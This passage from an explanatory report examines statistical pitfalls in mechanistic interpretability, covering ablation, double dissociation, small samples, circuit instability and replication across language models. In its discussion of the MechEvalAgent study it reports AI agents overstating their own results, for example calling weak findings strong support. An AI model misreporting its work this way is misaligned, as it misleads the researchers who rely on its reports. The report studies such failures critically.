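About 5 per cent of the transistors were necessary for exactly one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs form a perfect double dissociation, all or nothing and exactly repeatable, even though the chip has no Donkey Kong module. Its transistors carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition. A transistor can look specific to Donkey Kong because the other two games don't happen to need its operation before their first frame. Jonas and Kording expected the pattern not to generalise to other games.

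The processor does have modules, including registers, an instruction decoder and a unit for arithmetic. The lesions failed to reveal them because a game uses nearly all of them at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. For a language model, answering a science question is more like running a game than doing an addition, so the parts that matter only for science questions may have no single job that would justify calling them a module.

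### Backups, and strange states

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, as it did with GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, which have backups. So if ablating A "spares" task 2, that shows only that the network can do task 2 without A. The network may normally use A for both tasks but have a backup for A on only one of them.

One check is to ablate the suspected backup as well. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, did this in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. They compared heads whose gate opens mainly at the start-of-text marker with heads whose gate opens for two kinds of boundary token. They measured damage as the rise in loss in nats, where a rise of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

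In their larger model, removing both sets together raised the loss on predicting line breaks by 9.36 nats, while the increases from removing each set separately added up to 6.63. Jiang and Zhang take this as a sign that the sets aren't interchangeable. However, the same excess would appear if each set partly compensated for the other's removal. For tokens just after the start of a text, the joint increase was smaller than the sum, so the relation between two sets can depend on the task.

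Ablation can also put a network into states it never reaches by itself. In the smallest model of the earlier Mamba-1 series, Jiang and Zhang set the gates of the start-of-text channels to zero, which raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than doing the same to random channels. When they set the gates to one instead, the difference was 26.62 nats. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the second intervention must have made the model confidently wrong, which is hard to describe as the absence of a function.

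The effect also depended on what was altered. Jiang and Zhang selected heads in Mamba-2 by a signal that feeds the gate. Disturbing that signal changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A dissociation that appears under only one kind of ablation may reflect how later layers react to unusual inputs more than what the group does. The selectivity that Han and colleagues reported is more credible because it persisted when the method changed, although the damage was smaller.

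### Harder tasks and hand-picked units

Differences in difficulty can imitate a double dissociation too. Suppose two tasks draw on one shared resource, and two ablations damage it to different degrees:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After light damage | 80% correct | 60% correct |
| After heavy damage | 20% correct | 40% correct |

The lightly damaged network does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the heavily damaged one does better on task 2 than on task 1. A single resource can explain this apparent pair of opposite impairments, because the lightly damaged network beats the other on both tasks. Bullinaria calls such cases resource artefacts. To rule them out, researchers need to compare ablations within each task and find that ablation A does more harm than ablation B on task 1 and less harm on task 2. Li and Subramani's selectivity gap makes this comparison.

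Choosing the top-scoring units can produce a strong two-way dissociation even in a network that contains no groups. Suppose that removing any single neuron lowers performance on each of two tasks by a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Removing a neuron in the top 1 per cent for task 1 will then lower performance on task 1 by about 3.7 on average, but on task 2 by only 1. The reverse is true of the top 1 per cent for task 2.

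The effects in this example are real, so testing on fresh prompts would confirm them. If the scores also contain noise, selection exaggerates the effects, and fresh prompts would expose the exaggeration. But the network has no boundary between the selective neurons and the rest. A module should produce a gap in selectivity, with some neurons clearly selective for a task and few only moderately so. Researchers can look for this gap by plotting the selectivity of all the neurons, not just the top-ranked ones. In Han and colleagues' results, the separation faded steadily as the sets of neurons grew, which looks more like a gradual decline than a gap.

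The visual cortex is a biological example of such a continuum. Its map of the visual field has no natural division into modules, yet damage to different places in it blinds different parts of the field, so two patients can easily show a double dissociation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The argument also assumes that there is only one group of neurons for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the observed activity.

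They also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A". For each procedure, they searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, and tested the match by intervening on those neurons. Both procedures fitted the network perfectly, with 159 different ways of assigning steps to neurons in total. Someone looking for either a "not both" module or an "A without B" module could have found it in this same network, with perfect causal scores.

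These counts overstate the problem somewhat. A circuit with one harmless connection added counts as a new circuit, so the 85 circuits aren't all rival theories. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

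It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models, where nobody can enumerate the circuits. Jiang and Zhang offer one piece of evidence from the larger Mamba-2 model, where they compared the 254 start-of-text heads with 254 heads chosen for high activation. The two sets shared only 13 heads. Removing the first set raised the loss by 1.70 nats on tokens near the start of a text, and removing the second raised it by 2.40. At least one of the sets still had a clear effect without the shared heads, so those heads didn't account for all of the damage. A researcher who had tried only one selection method would have had good causal evidence for "the" start-of-text heads, but would have missed most of the other set.

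### A stronger test

A defender of ablation can accept all these counterexamples and reply that they defeat only a weak form of the test. Chater doubts that, as a general principle, double dissociation reliably uncovers structure, but thinks each case should be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, WB's inability to read made-up words is a challenge for some network models of reading.

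In the stronger test, researchers damage each group by degrees, measure the effect on many tasks, require selectivity in both directions, and compare the results with matched random groups. Most of the counterexamples would fail this test. Testing thirty games instead of three would probably show that many of the "Donkey Kong transistors" matter for other games. Repeating the lesions would show that the rare reversals in Malharin and colleagues' networks were the tail of a distribution. Gradual damage would reveal a shared resource, because which of the two tasks was more impaired would change as the damage increased.

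The random groups have to match in more than size. Jiang and Zhang asked models to retrieve a fact planted in a text of 1,024 tokens. Intact models succeeded in 30 of 30 trials, and models without their start-of-text units succeeded in none. Removing one random set of equal size did no harm. Removing other units with strong gate activity also did no harm in Mamba-2, but it made Mamba-1 fail every trial. The collapse in Mamba-1 was therefore no evidence that its start-of-text units were special, and a control matched only for size would not have revealed this.

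Plaut's network could correctly pass even the stronger test, because its two damage sites do differ in how much they matter for concrete and abstract words. Selective damage that passes this test shows that a particular network depends on a group of parts more for some tasks than for others, under the kinds of ablation used. This causal fact supports functional separation between the tasks tested.

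Selective damage doesn't identify the group's job, which would take the same patching between tasks that tests for reuse, and it doesn't establish independence.

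## How small samples weaken the conclusion

Even a flawless ablation experiment only establishes something about the network, tasks and prompts it used. Researchers usually want a wider conclusion, about tasks they didn't test or about language models in general. The sample size for that conclusion is the number of tasks or models they tested, so a study can make tens of thousands of measurements and still have a sample of six tasks or models.

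### What counts as one observation

The experimental unit is whatever counts as one independent observation for a given claim. Suppose researchers run 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks in one model. To test whether certain neurons matter for two-digit addition in that model, the units are the addition prompts, and 1,000 is plenty. To test whether reasoning tasks in general share neurons, the units are the tasks, so the sample size is six. Treating the 6,000 prompts as independent observations for the second claim would be pseudoreplication, like measuring 1,000 leaves on each of six trees and analysing them as 6,000 trees.

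The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value, makes the problem concrete. Suppose the effect of an ablation varies between tasks with a standard deviation of σₜ, and between prompts within a task with a standard deviation of σₚ. With *k* tasks and *n* prompts for each,

standard error = √( σₜ²/*k* + σₚ²/*kn* )

Adding prompts to each task reduces only the error that comes from variation between prompts, so the error from variation between tasks remains. With hypothetical standard deviations of 10 points between tasks and 40 points between prompts within a task, six tasks with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 4.4 points. Increasing this to 10,000 prompts per task lowers the standard error only to 4.1 points. Testing 24 tasks with 100 prompts each lowers it to 2.2 points and uses 2,400 prompts in total instead of 60,000.

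The comparison by Han and colleagues covers far more tasks than the other circuit comparisons described so far, but its sample size depends on the conclusion one draws from it:

| Claim | Unit | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| These neurons matter for this task in this model | Prompt | 204 to 2,664 per task |
| Formal reasoning tasks share neurons in this model | Task | 20 |
| Domains of thought in general have separate neurons | Domain | 4 |
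| Large language models in general are organised this way | Model | 6, from 4 families |

Each model comes from a single training run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers one model, often at one point in its training, and that even high-level findings can change with the random seed. A module that appears in one run might not appear in a second run of the same recipe.

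### What six or four cases can establish

Suppose a researcher finds that three arithmetic tasks overlap with one another, as do three grammar tasks, but the two groups hardly overlap. A permutation test compares this grouping with every other way of splitting the six tasks into two groups of three. There are only ten splits, including the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, however clean the separation is and however many prompts the researcher used. A seventh task raises the number of splits to 35 and lowers the minimum to about 0.03. Even then, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the real grouping separates the tasks better than every other split.

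A success rate estimated from a few candidates can be just as imprecise. If researchers test six candidate modules and confirm one, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 0.4 to 64 per cent. The result is therefore compatible both with genuine modules being very rare among such candidates and with most candidates being genuine.

Even when every model tested shows a pattern, a small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If six out of six models show it, the lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is the rate *p* for which *p*⁶ = 0.025, which is 54 per cent. Models from the same developer have a lot in common, so one could count families of models instead, and four out of four gives a lower limit of 40 per cent. A lower limit of 90 per cent would require 36 successes out of 36.

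These intervals assume a random sample of models, but Han and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models with public weights that could do most of the tasks. Four of the six came from two families. The intervals are therefore a best case for the claim about language models in general.

A count of the models that showed the effect doesn't measure how closely their results agree. The average accuracy lost within a domain ranged only from 18.2 to 26.4 points across the six models. Another model of the same kind is therefore unlikely to show no effect, but this narrow range is little help in predicting the result for a different kind of model.

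### Many pairs from few tasks

The 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks in Han and colleagues' ablation experiment aren't independent, because every task appears in 90 of them, 45 times as the source of the neurons and 45 times as the test. One unusually fragile task would raise the measured damage in the 45 pairs where it is the test.

The significance test correctly accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same task, since shuffling the domain labels keeps each task's pairs together. But the error bars in the main chart of ablation results are probably too narrow, because they are standard errors across pairs, which treat the pairs as independent.

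The average also depends on how one weights the pairs. Besides the 380 pairs from formal reasoning, the 580 pairs within a domain include 56 from language and 72 each from physical and social reasoning. Weighting the four domains' losses by these numbers reproduces the published average:

(380 × 32.0 + 56 × 20.4 + 72 × 16.0 + 72 × 7.9) / 580 = 25.9 points

Counting each domain once gives a smaller figure:

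(32.0 + 20.4 + 16.0 + 7.9) / 4 = 19.1 points

The loss outside the domain hardly changes, falling from 2.5 points to 2.4, so ablation does about eight times as much damage inside a domain as outside it, compared with ten times in the published average. The separation remains, but the published figure mostly reflects arithmetic, logic and code. For a claim about four domains, the second average seems better, because the published one depends on how many tasks the researchers happened to write for each domain.

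Fewer than 46 of the tasks are truly separate. The same arithmetic problems appear once in symbols and once in words. Three of the seven code tasks each cover a single pattern (conditionals, loops or list indexing) that also makes up about a fifth of one of the two mixed code tasks. Some of the overlap within formal reasoning is therefore close to the overlap of a task with itself.

### Low power and exaggerated effects

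A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Han and colleagues' results for social reasoning may illustrate the effect of low power. With only nine tasks, the ablation results weren't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that social reasoning has no separate neurons. Ablation did about four times as much damage inside the domain as outside it, almost the same ratio as for physical reasoning, where the difference was significant.

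Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose a group of neurons has a true selectivity gap of 5 points, and a study measures it with a standard error of 5 points. The estimate has to exceed 9.8 points to be significant at the 0.05 level, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. Significant estimates in the right direction are therefore at least about twice the true value, and they average about 12.5 points. With roughly eight times as many independent units, power would rise to 80 per cent, and significant estimates would average about 5.6 points.

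Button, Ioannidis and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Power Failure* (2013), where they estimated the median power of neuroscience studies at about 21 per cent. Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. If *R* is the odds that a hypothesis is true before the test, and α is the significance level, then the probability that a significant finding is true is

power × *R* / (power × *R* + α)

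Suppose one in five proposed modules is real, so *R* is 0.25, and α is 0.05. Then 80 per cent of significant findings are true if power is 80 per cent, but only half are true if power is 20 per cent. The formula assumes that researchers run one planned test of each hypothesis, so trying several analyses and reporting the best lowers the share of findings that are true.

### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

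So far, this report has treated circuits as fixed, but researchers estimate them from a sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a circuit changes when the sample changes. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than one in the prompt. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats (bootstrap resampling), and reran the circuit search on each.

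Two circuits for the same task in the same model had a Jaccard index of only 0.561, averaged over models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their edges.

One cause is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, even when the researchers measured the effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search must still select which edges to keep. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one fits in the circuit. With exact scores from 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so if the errors are independent, the weaker edge gets the higher average about a quarter of the time.

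The figure of 0.561 is hard to interpret because circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped much more (0.790), as did circuits from paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but newly generated datasets contain sampling noise too. Simple averages from two resamples of one dataset should differ about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size, so something else, perhaps dataset size, probably contributes to the gap.

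The circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour rather poorly. Those from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of inputs, on average. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits for indirect object identification had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model at least 69 per cent of the time. Their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. Trivial changes also look large when circuits are this small, since replacing one edge out of seven lowers the index to 0.75.

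Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples. Whatever the right threshold is, comparing tasks requires knowing this average. For example, if the circuits for addition and pronoun agreement have an index of 0.5, and resampling the addition prompts alone produces an index of 0.56, the two tasks' circuits are almost as similar as two estimates of the same circuit. Without the resampling figure, the 0.5 would look like partial separation.

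### Better estimates

Some of the variation comes from the scoring method, and Wu and colleagues found a way to reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in the activation, which works badly if most of that change happens in one of the steps between the corrupted input and the clean one. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step.

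Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. Its true contribution is 9. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 5, while CEAP gets 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9.

Wu and colleagues drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits on three tasks in four models. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and were about equally faithful. So the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured may not all be a property of language models.

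### Prompts with different templates

Circuits also vary with the prompts' templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with different words, and better scoring doesn't reduce this variation. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they tested, and in Pythia-160M. In one case, they patched a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence and found that it favoured singular verbs in another.

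Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with this. But they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues' two groups appeared.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a language allows endlessly many templates. They also tested whether models trained to have very few nonzero weights use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few parts for unrelated tasks.

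Having few templates can limit a study's conclusions as much as having few tasks. This may also affect Han and colleagues' results. Seven of their nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, in which two solved examples precede the question, and these seven supply 42 of the domain's 72 ordered pairs. Some of the neurons these tasks share may respond to the template instead of the physics. Han and colleagues' controls for similar prompts partly address this concern, but there is a more direct check. Three of the social tasks also use two solved examples. If the template matters, those three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other six social tasks do.

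### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether models use different mechanisms for common and rare words. In their main task, copying, the model reads a list of random words in which a run of five words appears twice, and has to supply the word that followed the run the first time. They drew three sets of words from each of four frequency bands, and three more from a mixture of all four. Using ACDC, which goes through edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, they found 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

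In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands had an average index of 0.366. The index for circuits from two sets of words in the same band was only slightly higher, at 0.385. Without this second figure, the first would look like strong evidence of specialisation. Across the five models, the gap between the two was 0.013 to 0.032. It was statistically reliable, but in the four larger models it amounted to 8 to 55 edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600.

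Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences affected what the circuits could do. They added the edges unique to one band to the edges common to all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers call the mismatch "phantom specialization".

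A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it could have found some. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and found that their method detected the difference. They also calculated that the main experiment had 80 per cent power to detect a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The experiment could have missed smaller advantages, as well as specialisation among features inside a component.

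Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is weak evidence for separation until someone has run each circuit on the other task. Kisako and colleagues did this for arithmetic and language, which is one reason to give their results more weight than overlap alone.

It also complicates Wu and colleagues' view that a model with different circuits for different templates uses redundant algorithms. Confirming that view would take more transfer tests like the one with the verbs. Still, near-zero overlap between groups of templates, with substantial overlap within them, is much harder to attribute to noise than a gap of 0.02.

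### Circuits with a guarantee

One remedy for unstable circuits is to run the search repeatedly and keep only the parts that recur. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability *p*, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often each part enters the circuit.
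3. Include a part if it enters in more than a fraction τ of the runs, exclude it if it stays out in more than a fraction τ, and otherwise make no decision.

With a confidence level that the researcher chooses, every decision to include or exclude a part stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples in the dataset, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

If *p* is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, *r* is 5. Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer parts than ordinary ones and were up to 56 per cent more accurate. Their tests covered image classifiers and GPT-2 small. The certified circuits also did better on unusual images, such as those from other datasets.

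The guarantee is narrow, however, because five changes are few in a dataset of 1,000 prompts. To allow for 100 changes, *p* has to be above 0.993, so each search would use only about seven of the 1,000 prompts. Even that wouldn't cover a new template, which changes every prompt. Certification is a good way to remove edges that depend on a handful of examples, but it can't make up for testing only one template or one model.

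### The case for a few examples

Studying a few cases in depth can still be useful, because a single counterexample can refute a general rule. Jonas and Kording needed only one microprocessor to refute the rule that selective damage reveals a module.

Searching each task repeatedly also takes a lot of computing. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of GPU time to find their circuits, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. They could have covered many more tasks in the same time by searching each one once, but without repeated searches they could not have shown that most of the differences were noise.

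How many cases a general claim needs depends on how much the cases vary. A chemist can learn the melting point of copper from one pure sample, because other pure samples behave the same way. Language models seem to be this uniform in some respects but not in others. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the parts that carried them out varied. Studying one model may therefore show fairly well what steps other models follow, but reveal little about where those steps happen.

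Agreement among models can also mislead if they all did the same task. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiment, circuits for rarer words worked better on common words than circuits for common words worked on rarer ones, in all five models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with subject–verb agreement, the result reversed in four of the five.

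## What has to be held out

Researchers can learn how far a result extends only by testing it on held-out data, meaning prompts, tasks, corpora or models that they used neither to find the modules nor to choose the analysis. What they need to hold out depends on their claim. Fresh prompts are the minimum, because a search tested on the same prompts it used can find a module in pure noise. But more copying prompts would not have shown Bayat Makou and colleagues that their result could reverse on a second task.

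### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, none of which matters for addition. A researcher scores every neuron on a set of addition prompts, and the scores are random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researcher keeps the top 0.1 per cent. On the same prompts, those 100 neurons average about 3.4. The average of 100 randomly chosen neurons would rarely be more than 0.2 from zero, so this looks like overwhelming evidence that the selected neurons matter for addition. On fresh prompts, the same 100 neurons get new random scores, which average about 0.

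Real scores combine each neuron's true effect with noise. If the true effects also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the top 100 neurons average 4.8 on the prompts the researcher used to choose them, but 2.4 on fresh ones. Using four times as many prompts would halve the noise and change these averages to 3.8 and 3.0.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) how easily this happens in brain imaging. They call it double dipping, which means using the same data to select measurements and to analyse them. In their first example, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers picked the voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then divided the data in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested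 it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

Random numbers put through the same analysis gave equivalent results, because the researchers had used all the data to pick the voxels before splitting it in half. When they picked the voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that finding was an illusion. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant, so that finding was real but had been exaggerated.

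In their second example, which concerns selectivity, they simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, then used the same data to compare A with B. A looked significantly stronger than B in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would have produced about five such errors. Similarly, if researchers choose "arithmetic neurons" because they matter more for arithmetic than for grammar, those neurons may also seem, in the same data, to matter more for arithmetic than for logic, even if they matter equally for both.

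Double dipping can also create spurious groups. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons after a manipulation, so they group the neurons by their activity before it. The neurons that started low now show an increase. But neurons with an unusually low first measurement tend to have a more ordinary second one, so noise alone could produce this apparent subgroup.

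Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. The researchers didn't conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, because some claims didn't depend on the distorted result and some distortions were probably small.

Among the circuit studies, Li and Subramani measured the damage on separate examples, so double dipping can't explain the selectivity of their neurons. Han and colleagues didn't split the items within a task, but they tested each task's neurons on other tasks, so they hadn't used most of the test prompts to select those neurons. When prompts are too scarce to set some aside, researchers can rotate the portion they hold out, as long as they repeat the selection from scratch each time.

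A prompt split doesn't protect against choices that researchers make after seeing the results. Li and Subramani's main text uses a cutoff of half the examples for a task's circuit because neuron circuits had almost no consistency under stricter cutoffs. This choice worked against one of the paper's main findings, that neuron circuits are inconsistent, and the appendix gives results for every cutoff. A less careful study could use the same freedom to improve its main result.

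### What each kind of new data can support

The table lists what researchers could hold out when testing a group of neurons they found with addition prompts in one model.

| What is new | Example | Claim that a successful test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Different numbers in the same sentence pattern | The effect isn't an accident of the original prompts |
| Templates | "Add 15 to 86" instead of "86 + 15 =" | The group matters for addition, not just for one way of writing it |
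| Tasks in the same domain | Subtraction or logic | The group serves formal reasoning more widely |
| Corpus | Sums that occur in ordinary documents | The effect exists outside prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose |
| Outcome measure | Correct written answers instead of the logit difference | The effect isn't peculiar to one score |
| Training run | The same recipe with a different random start | The recipe tends to produce such a group |
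| Model family | A model with another architecture and other training data | Such groups occur in more than one line of models |

Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing the others. For example, Han and colleagues covered four model families, but most of their physical reasoning tasks shared one template.

Circuits often pass the test on new prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits were about as accurate on a new draw of words as on the draw that produced them (96.3 and 96.4 per cent in Pythia-410M, with similarly small gaps in the other four models). *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuit behind the distinction between living and non-living things, and repeats the search with three random seeds and different subsets of prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1. The seeds apparently affected only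 the search, not the model's training, so this too is a test on new prompts.

That study also has an unusually demanding control. In GPT-2, ablating the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced accuracy to 2 per cent on 4,221 validation examples. The researchers then searched the next 180 edges for the most damaging alternative, trying each block of 20 in rank order and 100 random sets of 20. The most damaging set still left accuracy at 87 per cent. Choosing that set exaggerates the harm from the control, so any bias from the selection makes the gap between the control and the claimed circuit look smaller.

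Held-out prompts can't support a claim about language models in general, however many there are, because they all go through one set of weights. Suppose half of all training runs produce a separate group of neurons for arithmetic, and a researcher happens to study a run that did. The group will pass the test on a million fresh prompts, but the next training run still has only an even chance of producing such a group. The calculation that gave a lower limit of 54 per cent for six successes in six models gives 2.5 per cent for one success in one model.

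A new corpus tests whether a group looks separate only on prompts that researchers write themselves, which tend to be short, uniform and free of distractions. The next section describes an independent-corpus test on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A new outcome measure is useful because attribution patching selects parts by their effect on one number, usually the logit difference. Ablating those parts could change that number a lot without changing what the model writes.

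### Rerunning, direct replication and conceptual replication

Rerunning a study means using the original code, data and model to check that they reproduce the published numbers. A direct replication follows the original method with new data, such as new addition prompts or a newly trained model. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different method, for instance by learning masks over the weights instead of using attribution patching.

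If the rerun fails, there is probably a bug or a missing file, and the claim may still be true. If a direct replication fails, either the original result was a fluke or it depended on some condition that nobody recorded. A failed conceptual replication is the hardest to interpret, because defenders of the claim can blame the new method. But a successful one is especially valuable, since two different methods are less likely to produce the same artefact.

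Li and Subramani ran something close to a conceptual replication by using both EAP-IG and relevance patching. The two methods identified mostly different neurons for the same task, but both sets were selective. This replicates the claim that a task has selective neurons, but not the claim that these particular neurons are *the* circuit for the task.

*The Story is Not the Science*, a February 2026 preprint by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, examines whether interpretability projects pass more basic checks. They built an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, that runs a project's code and compares the project's conclusions with its results. It also attempts an independent replication from the plan and code, without access to the report, so that it can't copy the reported findings. They tested it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had repeated well-known work, ten in which an AI agent had explored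 an open question, and ten repositories by human researchers.

Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and about 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check, which covers whether the conclusions follow from the results. One AI agent looking for the indirect-object circuit reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit it found retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. One human repository lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments.

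These failure rates make the problems sound worse than they are, because a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three evaluations, and some checks concerned minor faults such as redundant code. AI agents produced two thirds of the projects, so the rates aren't an estimate for published papers, though the human repositories passed a similar share of the individual checks (79 per cent, compared with 75 to 76). Three of the paper's own authors served as the human judges, one per project, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80 per cent of the checks. They agreed with versions of the evaluator that couldn't run the code only about 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that reading a paper, or even its code, is a poor substitute for running the code.

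The study is much less informative about whether findings generalise. A finding passed if MechEvalAgent could verify it with at least one example on a new model. The agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model. If each attempt were an independent chance to pass, a finding that held in only a third of models would pass about 70 per cent of the time. Sometimes the agent checked only whether the early layers played a similar role in the new model, and the human judges considered this insufficient.

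### What recurs across training runs and models

Networks that learn the same task don't always learn it the same way. Biderman and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 on training runs near the threshold at which an ability emerges. Chance differences between the runs led to distinct clusters of behaviour, which corresponded to different internal mechanisms. If runs cluster like this, their average may describe none of them, so researchers need to report the runs individually.

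Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found more agreement. They traced circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. But individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model maintained its performance.

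The steps of the computation were more stable than the heads. For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected kind of head, such as S-inhibition heads. These heads generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of a step, and more than 70 per cent of the final one, and the shares did not change dramatically once the circuit had formed. The circuit varied somewhat with model size, since it included heads that detect duplicate tokens in the larger models but not in Pythia-160M.

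This is good evidence that a procedure can persist when the parts that carry it out change, but it covers only one procedure in one model family. All the Pythia models also learned from the same data. Heads were included only if ablating them showed that they contributed to the task, which probably raised the measured shares somewhat. Comparing sizes and checkpoints also doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the same model again.

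A few small studies have compared repeated runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar points in every run of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four runs of a small model, but examined the first run much more closely than the other three. These results concern one simple type of head and the broad arrangement of a model, so neither establishes that separate modules recur.

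Features also vary because researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the data and the data order the same, and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1).

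The autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features in Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was larger. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they weren't simply noise. The standard autoencoder, which penalises total activity, was more stable than the newer TopK type, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once.

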